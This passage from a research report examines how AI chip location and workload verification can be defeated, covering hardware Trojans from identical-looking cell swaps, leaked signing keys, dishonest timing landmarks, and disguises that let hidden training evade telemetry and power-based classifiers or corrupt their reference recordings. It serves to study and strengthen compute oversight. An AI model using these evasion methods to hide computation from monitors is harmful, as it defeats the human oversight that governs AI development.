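In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find altered circuits by photographing them. One team made small changes to the design files of four chips. The other looked for mismatches between those files and electron-microscope images of the backs of the real chips. Changing the file rather than the chip produces the same kind of mismatch at far lower cost.

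Many of the changes replaced one standard cell with another. Standard cells are ready-made blocks that perform simple logical operations, and designers build chips from millions of them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method.

| Process | Swapped cells found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swapped cells found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
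|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The apparently complete success in 2026 was on swaps that the 2023 team had not chosen to be hard to see, so Dorschel and colleagues asked which swaps a clever attacker would choose. They compared the positions of the vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. At 28 nanometres they found five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had a pair whose patterns were almost identical. In most of the matching pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs for the same inputs.

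A few swaps of this kind can seriously compromise a processor's security. The team took an open-source processor that uses RISC-V, as the H100's security processors do, and changed two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version. In both versions, this made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The team didn't manufacture these designs. The flaw would also become obvious as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A Trojan that stayed hidden until its owner activated it would need more swaps, which would give inspectors more to find.

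Better microscopes may not solve this. Some techniques can reveal differences in how the silicon was chemically treated, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to apply across a whole chip. They also predict that cells will become harder to distinguish as circuits shrink, although their evidence includes nothing newer than one 28-nanometre chip.

A cooperating designer can leave out the identical cells so that inspectors can check the chip. The five identical pairs at 28 nanometres involved nine types of cell, and removing all nine from the processor design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the nine, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design.

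All this assumes a trustworthy layout file. Comparing a chip with its file can't reveal a backdoor that is in the file, which is what a Chinese regulator would most want to rule out in an Nvidia GPU. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) adds that imaging is slow and costly, often destroys the chip, and commonly requires a trusted reference. Nvidia doesn't publish its layouts, so a foreign inspector would have nothing to compare the images with.

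Software that searches the design itself isn't yet a good substitute. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted Trojan-like patterns in designs of realistic size, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The team generated its own test cases, so other Trojans might be easier to catch.

### Keys that got out

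Stealing a signing key takes much less skill than altering a chip, and it has happened repeatedly in the computer industry. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and then leaked two of the company's certificates for signing Windows software and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used the certificates to disguise malware.

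In spring 2023, another gang stole data from the PC maker MSI and published it. The security company Binarly found that the data included keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for more than 100. Boot Guard is an Intel feature that checks a PC's earliest firmware before running it. It checks against a value stored in fuses, so MSI couldn't replace the keys on PCs it had already sold.

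Binarly reported a third case, PKfail, in July 2024. More than 200 device models from companies including Dell, Gigabyte and Supermicro relied on a firmware supplier's test key, even though the key was labeled as not to be trusted. Someone had posted a copy in a public code repository in 2022, protected by a four-character password. Anyone with the key could get around Secure Boot, which stops a computer from loading unapproved software as it starts.

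None of these keys could sign a GPU attestation, but the known cases probably understate how often keys are leaked or stolen. The public learned of these leaks because criminals wanted a ransom or researchers looked for them, whereas an intelligence agency with a stolen key would keep the theft secret.

For the Malaysian GPU, the consequences would depend on the key:

- A factory's copy of the device identity keys would be the best prize. An owner who wanted to hide 72 GPUs in Shanghai could load their keys into decoys without opening or ruining a single chip. The registry wouldn't help, because each key would answer exactly once.
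- An enrolment key would let a thief invent GPUs, though only if the registry accepted them.
- A firmware-signing key would let an owner run altered firmware. The verifier should still reject the altered firmware's report, because its hash isn't on the approved list. But code running on the GPU's security processor might be able to read the identity key, and the owner could then go back to the approved version.

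A manufacturer could reduce the first risk by having each chip generate its own secret and reveal only the public counterpart, so the factory never has the secret and can't copy it. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's random number generator, whose output a hardware Trojan could make predictable.

### An update with a valid signature

Malicious firmware can pass verification without anyone stealing a signing key if the manufacturer signs it and adds its hash to the approved list, perhaps because a corrupt employee arranged it or a government ordered it. The GPU accurately reports its new firmware, the verifier finds a match, and the check passes.

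The 60-day rule for firmware updates would help against a dishonest administrator, but it would also force an owner who distrusts an update to install it or fail the check. BIS would probably accept that tradeoff, since it trusts Nvidia more than it trusts the owner, though a Chinese company with legally exported chips might not.

Publishing the source code would help if outsiders could build the firmware themselves and get the same hash. A public record of every version the manufacturer had signed would also help, because a secret version for one customer would stand out. Neither measure guarantees that anyone will notice a well-disguised flaw in the published code.

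### One false landmark

A chip's signature proves that the chip replied to a landmark, but the verifier relies on the landmark to report how long the reply took. Suppose a chip has been moved to Shanghai, and a compromised landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives its reply after 40 ms but records 2 ms. At fibre speed, a 2 ms round trip would place the chip within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur.

Honest landmarks don't necessarily reveal the false report. One in Singapore also receives a reply after about 40 ms, which correctly places the GPU within 4,000 km, a circle that contains both Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur. If the verifier takes the area where all the landmarks' circles overlap, it places the GPU in Kuala Lumpur, as the false report was meant to make it do. A fast reply to an honest landmark near Shanghai could contradict this result, but the owner can prevent that by adding delay.

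It is safer to judge each landmark's result separately and count how many of them rule out China. One honest, fast measurement is enough to rule it out. If up to *f* landmarks may be dishonest, the verifier should therefore require fast replies at *f* + 1 of them, so that at least one is honest. The same *f* landmarks could also report slow times to make an honest owner look guilty. To prevent that, there must be *f* + 1 honest landmarks in range as well, which gives a total of

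$$n \ge 2f + 1$$

Protection against one dishonest landmark therefore takes three landmarks, and protection against two takes five. The table shows the outcomes for three landmarks under different rules. The last column assumes each landmark has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest and willing to help the smuggler.

| Landmarks that must rule out China | Dishonest ones needed to hide a moved chip | Dishonest ones needed to fail an honest owner | Chance that enough are dishonest to hide a chip |
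|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 | 14% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.7% |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 0.01% |

IAPS estimates that each landmark costs about $25,000 a year, so two extra ones near Kuala Lumpur would cost about $50,000 a year and could serve every chip in the area. Making landmarks independent of each other is harder than adding more of them. Three servers that belong to Nvidia provide no more independence than one, and the same might be true of three companies' servers if they all run the same vulnerable software.

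Landmarks can also time one another. A server that claims to be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Shanghai can't answer a landmark in Singapore within a few milliseconds. This check would also catch honest mistakes, such as the wrongly registered probe in Alpay and Alpay's experiment. It wouldn't catch a landmark that is in the right place but falsifies the times for one customer.

A dishonest registry can hide a chip by falsifying its records, even if it plays no part in timing measurements. A bribed clerk could change the permitted site for the 72 GPUs in Shanghai, or record them as scrapped. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring manufacturing publish its own table of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. Publishing site and ownership records in the same way would expose later changes, but not entries that were false from the start.

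*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the FlexHEG report, warns that governments may be able to make companies falsify such records. It also suggests sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it harder to write off a working chip as scrap.

### The seller as verifier

Nvidia's location software times replies from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia servers, as TRT World reported. Nvidia also certifies the chips' keys, publishes the approved hashes, answers the revocation queries and earns money from selling the chips. In the formula above, a single dishonest party could control all *n* landmarks.

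CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that companies would run the verification themselves and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It presents this as a privacy safeguard. On the same page, it also says that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, and quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that they "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Together, these points suggest that the companies would have a financial reason not to look very hard for diversion.

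Nvidia could undermine verification without forging anything, by setting a generous time limit for replies, accepting that an unresponsive chip is probably in storage, or taking months to investigate a suspicious reply. Each decision would look like ordinary consideration for a customer, and no cryptographic check could distinguish it from deliberate leniency.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers aren't responsible for what happens after resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. This gives a seller some reason to avoid finding out. But under BIS guidance, exporters must follow up on warning signs and should not avoid relevant information. Nvidia also has a lot to lose if Congress or BIS decides that it hid a diversion. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has falsified a location check, so the objection is to the incentive rather than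 to anything the company has done.

Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS or independent auditors accredited by BIS could serve as verifier instead of the exporter. No system for accrediting auditors exists yet, and if exporters chose and paid them, some of the conflict of interest would return. A cheaper improvement would be to send BIS the raw response times and a list of chips that didn't respond, and let it recheck a random sample of chips using landmarks that Nvidia doesn't control. The government would then hold more data about Nvidia's customers, which the supporters' arrangement is meant to avoid.

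### The backdoor dispute

Nvidia says publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It rejects the Chinese cybersecurity regulator's concern that its location features could be back doors for the United States, and describes its tool as optional software that customers install themselves.

In the United States, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the Chip Security Act would create new vulnerabilities in chips that the country and its allies also use. An attacker who broke into the tracking system could learn where sensitive government chips are, and in the worst case might disable them. The Center also notes that the Senate version of the bill would order a study of ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips, and fears that this would lead to a compulsory kill switch.

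CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches and that timing reveals a chip's location only to within about 50 miles. It says the software could not access the data on the chip or slow the chip down.

Both sides overstate what the bill says. Under the passage that CAIS Action Fund quotes, nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism such as a kill switch. The passage doesn't ban such mechanisms or stop a later law from requiring them. The bill does order a study of the idea, but it doesn't follow that manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch, as the Center claims.

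Coarse location data also offers less protection in a desert than in a city, because a fifty-mile circle of desert may contain only one large data centre. The registry already records the owner and the permitted site, and regular checks would show when thousands of chips at one site stopped responding at the same time. That information might be useful to a foreign military planner even if nobody could read any files.

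The supporters have the better argument on access to data, though. A GPU already runs whatever firmware Nvidia signs. If the US government could secretly force Nvidia to sign a harmful update, it could do so whether or not the chip answered location checks. A buyer who fears this has reason to distrust the whole GPU, with or without the location feature. The feature does add a regular outside connection, a database worth stealing and more software that could contain mistakes.

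Some of that added risk is avoidable. Nvidia has said that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Software controlled by the chip's owner can still be used to verify location, as long as the GPU signs each timed reply with its own key, because the owner's software can't forge the signature. The owner could therefore inspect the software and watch everything it sends. Giving the owner this control is harder when verifying how the chip is used, because that check needs information the owner might want to hide or falsify.

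Critics usually cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993, as a precedent. It encrypted calls and data but left the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T reported a serious flaw in it. Only one commercial phone included the chip, according to the Center, and political support for it disappeared.

CAIS Action Fund is right that a location check differs from Clipper, since it needs no special decryption key and doesn't read messages. But Clipper's flaw is a more useful precedent than either side suggests, because it let the people Clipper was meant to control escape it, which is also the main danger when a chip's owner is the suspect. The researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data field on which government access depended, and so keep the encryption while locking the government out. The Center misdescribes the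 flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor.

### Remedies between rivals

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check Malaysian data centres without convincing China that the system is fair. But two rival states verifying a treaty need evidence that both believe, and neither will accept the other's assurances about the root of trust.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the FlexHEG report, says that the devices would have to be fully open source for this reason. An open layout gives each side a trusted reference to compare chip images against. Publishing the design of a small guarantee processor is also much easier than publishing that of a whole GPU, because Nvidia's trade secrets are mostly in the GPU. But each side still needs evidence that the factory made the published design, and experts can miss a weakness that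 a state hid in the design.

Joint observation of chip manufacturing addresses the risk of a compromised factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it feasible to monitor AI chip production, because most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. It acknowledges that China is developing its own supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists cameras, stock audits and employee interviews among the options for monitoring production.

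*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that cheating would be extremely difficult if chips were randomly sampled and imaged. An attacker would have to compromise several machines unnoticed, alter particular batches, steer those chips to a compromised testing site and hope that the sampling and imaging missed them. The paper also recommends publishing the oversight process and paying outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it. Secrecy would achieve little because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the process anyway.

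That argument is convincing for an attack on selected batches, but less so for the change that Perez and Pagliarini made to the layout file before manufacture began. Every machine in the plant would then work properly and reproduce the Trojan in every chip. Observers would also have to compare the layout file that the designers approved with the one that the foundry uses to make its masks, the stencils for the circuits.

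If other safeguards fail, inspectors can still look for a Trojan by destroying and examining randomly chosen chips. A Trojan in the masks is in every chip, so examining a few closely should be enough if the Trojan is visible at all. If it is in only 1% of the chips, inspectors need a sample of about 300, as they do for tampering. At $30,000 per GPU, that would destroy $9 million of chips before any laboratory costs, but destroying small guarantee processors would cost far less. No number of examinations would reveal a swap between two cells that look identical, so the designers would have to exclude such pairs first.

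Petrie and Aarne also suggest reducing reliance on any one chip by putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each FlexHEG unit. The unit would act only when two of them agree. One compromised processor then couldn't approve a forbidden job alone, although they warn that it might still sabotage the GPU. Two rivals would have to agree on who makes the third processor and on an enclosure for all three that both trust.

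Splitting authority over updates limits the damage from a stolen key or a corrupt official. Clipper split each chip's key between two agencies, but both belonged to the US government, so the split would not have reassured a foreign buyer. Petrie and Aarne propose that an update require signatures from *k* of *n* parties. Any *k* parties can then approve a harmful update, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block a useful one.

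If three of five parties must sign a firmware update, it takes three parties to impose an update or to block one. If there are only two rivals and both must sign, neither can impose an update alone, but either can block one. A state that had secretly found a flaw in the current firmware could then refuse the patch and keep exploiting the flaw. An update could also change the rules for approving later updates, so the parties would be wise to set the highest threshold for updates that do this.

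Finally, each side could run its own verifier, with its own landmarks and copy of the registry, so that neither has to trust the other's verdict. The two sides would still need a rule for resolving disagreements, and two verifiers that examine the same false certificate will both accept it.

| Remedy | Case it mainly addresses | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Open designs | Backdoors in the design or firmware | Changes at the factory, stolen keys, dishonest landmarks and registries |
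| Jointly observed manufacture | Changes at the factory, copying of device keys | Flaws in the approved design, later updates, misuse by the verifier |
| Random destructive examination | Changes to the silicon | Cells that look identical, stolen keys, everything after manufacture |
| Split signing authority | Malicious updates, theft of a single key | Hidden circuits, copied device keys, vetoes of useful patches |
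| Separate verifiers for each side | Dishonest landmarks, registries and verdicts | A compromised manufacturer, and spying by either verifier |

A verifier that disables chips is the hardest case for these remedies. A split key would stop one state from sending the shutdown command alone, but a majority could still agree to shut down a rival's data centres. If chips instead rely on expiring licences that need several signatures to renew, one state can stop them by withholding its signature. The only complete protection is to build chips that nobody can switch off remotely, but that would remove a way to stop an owner who openly breaks the rules.

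## Tests of methods for verifying what chips were used for

A timed, signed reply can show that the Malaysian GPU was near Kuala Lumpur at a particular moment, which rules out its having been in Shanghai at that moment. Evidence that a GPU was used for one purpose doesn't rule out other uses, because a GPU that was answering customers' questions at noon could have been training a forbidden model at one o'clock, or doing a little of both at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, therefore separates two tasks for the verifier, checking that the declared work is what the owner says it is and checking that the owner did no other work.

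The verifier should also learn as little as possible about the work itself. A company's code, data and models are trade secrets, and some of a state's may be military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to demonstrate compliance may leave it less secure.

Suppose the licence for the Malaysian site allows inference (running a finished AI model) but not training (adjusting a model's weights). The table lists the main ways to check whether the site complies.

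| Method | What the verifier observes | Adversary it can survive | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the GPU's own sensors | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | A customer's program that hasn't broken into the host | The driver and host (link 5) |
| Operation counter | How many calculations the chip did | A program, and also an administrator if the chip protects and signs the count | The device key, firmware and signed report (links 1 to 4) |
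| Signed workload log | Records of jobs and snapshots of models | The same, if the chip itself writes the log | Links 1 to 4, and link 5 if host software writes the log |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | An owner who lies about declared work | An honest log, a trusted cluster and the verifier (link 9) |
| Outside sensor or network tap | Electric current, power or data traffic | A program or administrator, and an owner who can't reach the device | Custody of the device, the registry (link 8) and the verifier (link 9) |

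### Classifiers and the people who try to fool them

Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. In training, the GPU follows each forward pass through the model with a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, to work out how to change the weights. The backward pass affects the GPU's power and memory use, so a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, can learn to recognise training without access to the code or data.

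Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model in tests with cooperating operators. Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguised their work.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings every second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then retrained their classifier to recognise them. It was 98.2% accurate across all the runs.

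Researchers tested how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise by leaving each of 20 families of disguise out of its training data in turn. It still recognised at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several GPUs together, which is how developers train large models. It did much worse against attackers who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, recognising only 43% of their training in the worst case.

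Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the advantage, because retraining always restored detection of the tricks the classifier had seen. But retraining helps only if the regulator learns of the trick, and an owner with a leaked copy of the regulator's classifier would have no reason to publish one. In the last round, the attackers evaded the classifier then in use up to 94% of the time.

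The classifier also raised false alarms, misclassifying about 3% of readings from other work as training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs running only inference would have about 300 flagged at any moment, so a regulator would have to wait for repeated alarms from the same GPU.

All these results assume genuine readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. An honest data centre can therefore use the classifier to check its customers, as long as no customer's program takes over the host, but BIS can't rely on it when it suspects the data centre itself.

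Monfared and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need trusted counters. The verifier sends the GPU puzzles that need a lot of computation or memory and times the answers, which arrive late if the GPU is busy with other work. They designed the method for cases where neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy, but they describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The verifier also can't tell from a late answer whether the other work is training. An owner could presumably have a spare GPU of the same model answer instead, unless the puzzle also identifies the chip.

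### Counters

A rule might limit the amount of computation instead of banning training. Ansari compares three ways to count operations on the chip: the H100's existing performance counters, circuits scattered across the chip, and FlexHEG's guarantee processor. The existing counters are the cheapest option and the weakest, since they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari suggests using them where cloud providers cooperate. On-chip metering still needs basic development, and one assessment Ansari cites found no working prototypes.

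Even an unforgeable count of a chip's operations needs interpretation. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, so the count has to distinguish between the two. The count doesn't show whether the operations were for training or inference. It also covers only one chip, so if a thousand GPUs work on the same model, the verifier has to know which thousand counts to add together.

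### Shavit's scheme and the problem of replay

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the idea that a regulator could check a large training run by sampling it. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the code, data and intermediate weights. An inspector would examine some of the chips, and the developer would have to show which run each snapshot came from. The inspector could re-run a short stretch of the transcript to check that the declared computation turns one set of saved weights into the next. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of hidden training.

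Chinchilla, the language model in Shavit's title, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. If its developer had divided the transcript into 10,000 stretches and falsified 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including a false one, as with random inspection of chips. Re-running 300 stretches means repeating 3% of the work, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, a plausible rate for an H100, this would take about five days on a cluster of 100 GPUs, which a government could afford.

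Progress on the parts of the scheme has been uneven. Monfared and colleagues say that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log, so the snapshots would need at least new firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, proposes doing the re-running in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak their secrets. In 2025, RAND still listed building such clusters as an open task.

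Exact replay is difficult because GPUs running at full speed don't necessarily add numbers in the same order each time, so rounding errors differ slightly. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on auditing outsourced training, says that exact replay is hard to deploy in optimised training, and that techniques for making runs reproducible can raise costs or change how training normally works. If the verifier instead accepts small mismatches, a dishonest developer may be able to hide something within the tolerance. RAND lists tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-running as another unsolved problem. A cryptographic proof that the computation was correct would remove the need for replay, but *OVIG* considers current proof systems too costly for routine training of large models.

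Much of this research also protects a customer who has paid for training and fears that the provider did less than promised. A regulator is concerned about work the owner did not declare, and even a perfect proof of the declared work does not show what the GPU did for the rest of the day.

### A probe on the power cable

An outside sensor can monitor a chip all day, and the owner's software can't change its readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

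Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to mislead the classifier, using four disguises that cut training speed by 28–69%. They tested it on each disguise after it had learned from the other three, and it recognised at least 99% of training in three of the four cases. The exception mixed occasional small updates to a model with long stretches of inference, and the classifier recognised only 48–88% of that training, depending on the model. An extra rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method would handle a new disguise.

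*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The owner declares what the GPU does, the verifier records the supply current during examples of that work, and the system raises an alarm whenever the current differs from those recordings. On one H200 running a small model, the system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The hidden training was not adapted to the detector.

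The reference recording is the weak point because the verifier makes it on the suspect's chip. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the 28-minute recording that sets the alarm threshold, the system completely missed the best-hidden training run. It still flagged undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the failure. An inspector would have to control what runs during the recording and later test the system with hidden training.

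Kimpson also applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to these recordings. One missed the best-hidden run entirely. The other caught it but classified every recording of the GPU reading prompts, a normal part of inference, as training. The equipment and models differed between the studies, but a regulator would face such differences at every site, so 97% looks optimistic for performance in the field.

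### How much a power meter can miss

A simple power meter might at least limit how much hidden work is possible. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out the limit. Let *D* be the number of declared operations, *H* the number of hidden ones, and *r* the energy that each kind of operation takes. The meter measures a total of

$$E = r_D D + r_H H + E_0$$

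where *E*₀ covers cooling, idling and other overhead. An honest operation uses more or less energy depending on the data, and the verifier has to allow for the most expensive case. An owner can choose the cheapest case and spend the difference on hidden work, up to

$$H \le \frac{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})D + \Delta E_0}{r_H}$$

where Δ*E*₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead. The hidden work must also fit into the GPU's spare time.

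On A100s, the declared operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, while a hidden one could take as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work on 8-bit integers runs up to twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. The 1.16 figure is a limit on what the meter can exclude, not a demonstrated attack, but Kimpson and colleagues did hide work equal to 0.41 times the GPU's capacity without increasing total energy.

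| What the verifier knows besides total energy | Hidden work it can't exclude, as a share of capacity | The same, in full-time GPUs at a site with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 11,600 |
| Also the energy that the declared work takes, from re-running it | 0.34 | 3,400 |
| Also that hidden work resembles one of two tested AI workloads | 0.071 | 710 |
| Also that the GPU was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 590 |

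The improvement to 0.34 requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to check that from outside. Without the clock speed, re-running the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. Even the result in the last row would allow 5.8 × 10²³ unmetered operations in about five weeks, though not all of them would be useful for training.

The pattern of power use over time may be more informative than the total. When many GPUs train one model, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same three researchers, presents a method for detecting this rhythm. The method can follow the rhythm even if it drifts, and needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96%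 of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Of eight kinds of disguise tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. The strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93% more computation to train a model equally well, or 81% more after tuning. A company might decide that this isn't worth it, but a government that badly wants a secret model could well accept using nearly twice the computation. The power traces were simulated, and the method can also mistake other work with a similar rhythm for training.

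There is much less evidence for network taps. A tap would copy the data passing between chips so that the verifier could compare it with the declared work. RAND listed both suitable taps and the software to analyse their data as open problems. Scher and Thiergart prefer to restrict the traffic. In their example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for the text that customers send and receive, but too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. This method needs no access to code and no classifier, but somebody would have to check that the owner hadn't added another cable.

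### Fifty-eight small jobs

None of these methods is enough if the verifier examines each job separately. Suppose a rule requires cloud providers to report any training job of more than 10²² operations. A developer could present a Chinchilla-sized run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each, and providers would not have to report any of them, even if they kept perfect records. With 1,000 GPUs at the speed assumed above, each job would take about seven hours.

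If the providers combined their records, any two of the jobs would add up to more than the limit. A classifier that recognised only 43% of training jobs should still find about 25 of the 58, unless the same disguise worked every time. Connecting the jobs would be harder, because they might be under different company names in countries that don't share records. Each job has to continue from weights that an earlier one produced, so providers could record a hash of the weights at the start and end of each job and look for matches. A trivial change to the weights between jobs would defeat that comparison, so customer identity checks are at least as important as measurements of the chips.

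The developer could also run jobs at several sites at once. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could combine sites with around 5,000 chips each, so exempting small data centres may not be safe. *Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately assumes that such training will lose little efficiency, and concludes that rules must cover small sites as well as large ones. Limits on outside traffic would also become less effective as developers found ways to train with less communication.

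None of these checks cover chips missing from the registry. At the same assumed speed, 72 GPUs, the number in the Shanghai rack, could do 5.8 × 10²³ operations in less than eight months. Larger runs are much harder to hide this way. A US order in force until January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and 72 such GPUs would need more than a century to complete a run that large. A few missing racks therefore matter much less for a treaty on the very largest models than for a ban on all training above Chinchilla's size.

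### Trusting the chip or trusting the inspector

RAND proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, and two use devices outside the chips: network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. RAND argues that a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, but expects that the technical layers could be circumvented until much more research is done.

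Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They doubted that a verifier could identify training by a well-resourced state from power use alone, but thought temporary access to the code might make this feasible, since the verifier could then record correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's experiment partly supports them, as long as the owner can't corrupt the recording.

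Hardened chips would protect against the hostile program and, if the design works as intended, the administrator. They would give the verifier the most detailed evidence, but an owner with physical access could still attack them, and existing chips might need replacing. They would also make the manufacturer a more serious adversary, a risk that BIS would probably accept more readily than China would.

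Outside measurement largely removes the need to trust the manufacturer, and the administrator can't forge the readings. The owner might still tamper with the sensor or feed power around it, so an inspector has to guard the equipment. The inspector is also a possible adversary, who could be bribed by the owner or could be a spy. Spying is a real danger. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from computers to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text. A slower sensor might leak less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well at 1/256 of the original data rate, but they didn't test whether secrets could still be recovered from the slower recordings.

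RAND describes its layers as largely independent, so that one would catch what another missed, but the classifier tests give some reason to doubt this. In the worst cases, the classifier using the GPU's own sensors missed 57% of disguised training and the classifier using the current probe missed 52%. If those failures were independent, both would miss the same training only about 30% of the time. But the hardest disguise to detect was the same in both studies, small updates mixed with inference, so a developer who had beaten one classifier would probably be close to beating the other. A whistleblower programme fails for different reasons, such as loyal or frightened staff, so it would probably add more to a power meter than a second classifier would.

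## Field evidence: smuggling cases and deployed tracking

In the best-documented cases of AI chip smuggling, prosecutors describe shell companies, false paperwork and fake servers, but no stolen keys or forged signatures. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but others deny the charges or have not yet answered them, so much of the evidence is still allegation.

### The replica servers

The largest of these cases concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

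The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. The servers typically went from the United States to Super Micro's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in about three weeks of April and May 2025. That would buy roughly 17,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, but the number shipped was probably lower because the price includes the rest of each server.

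Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

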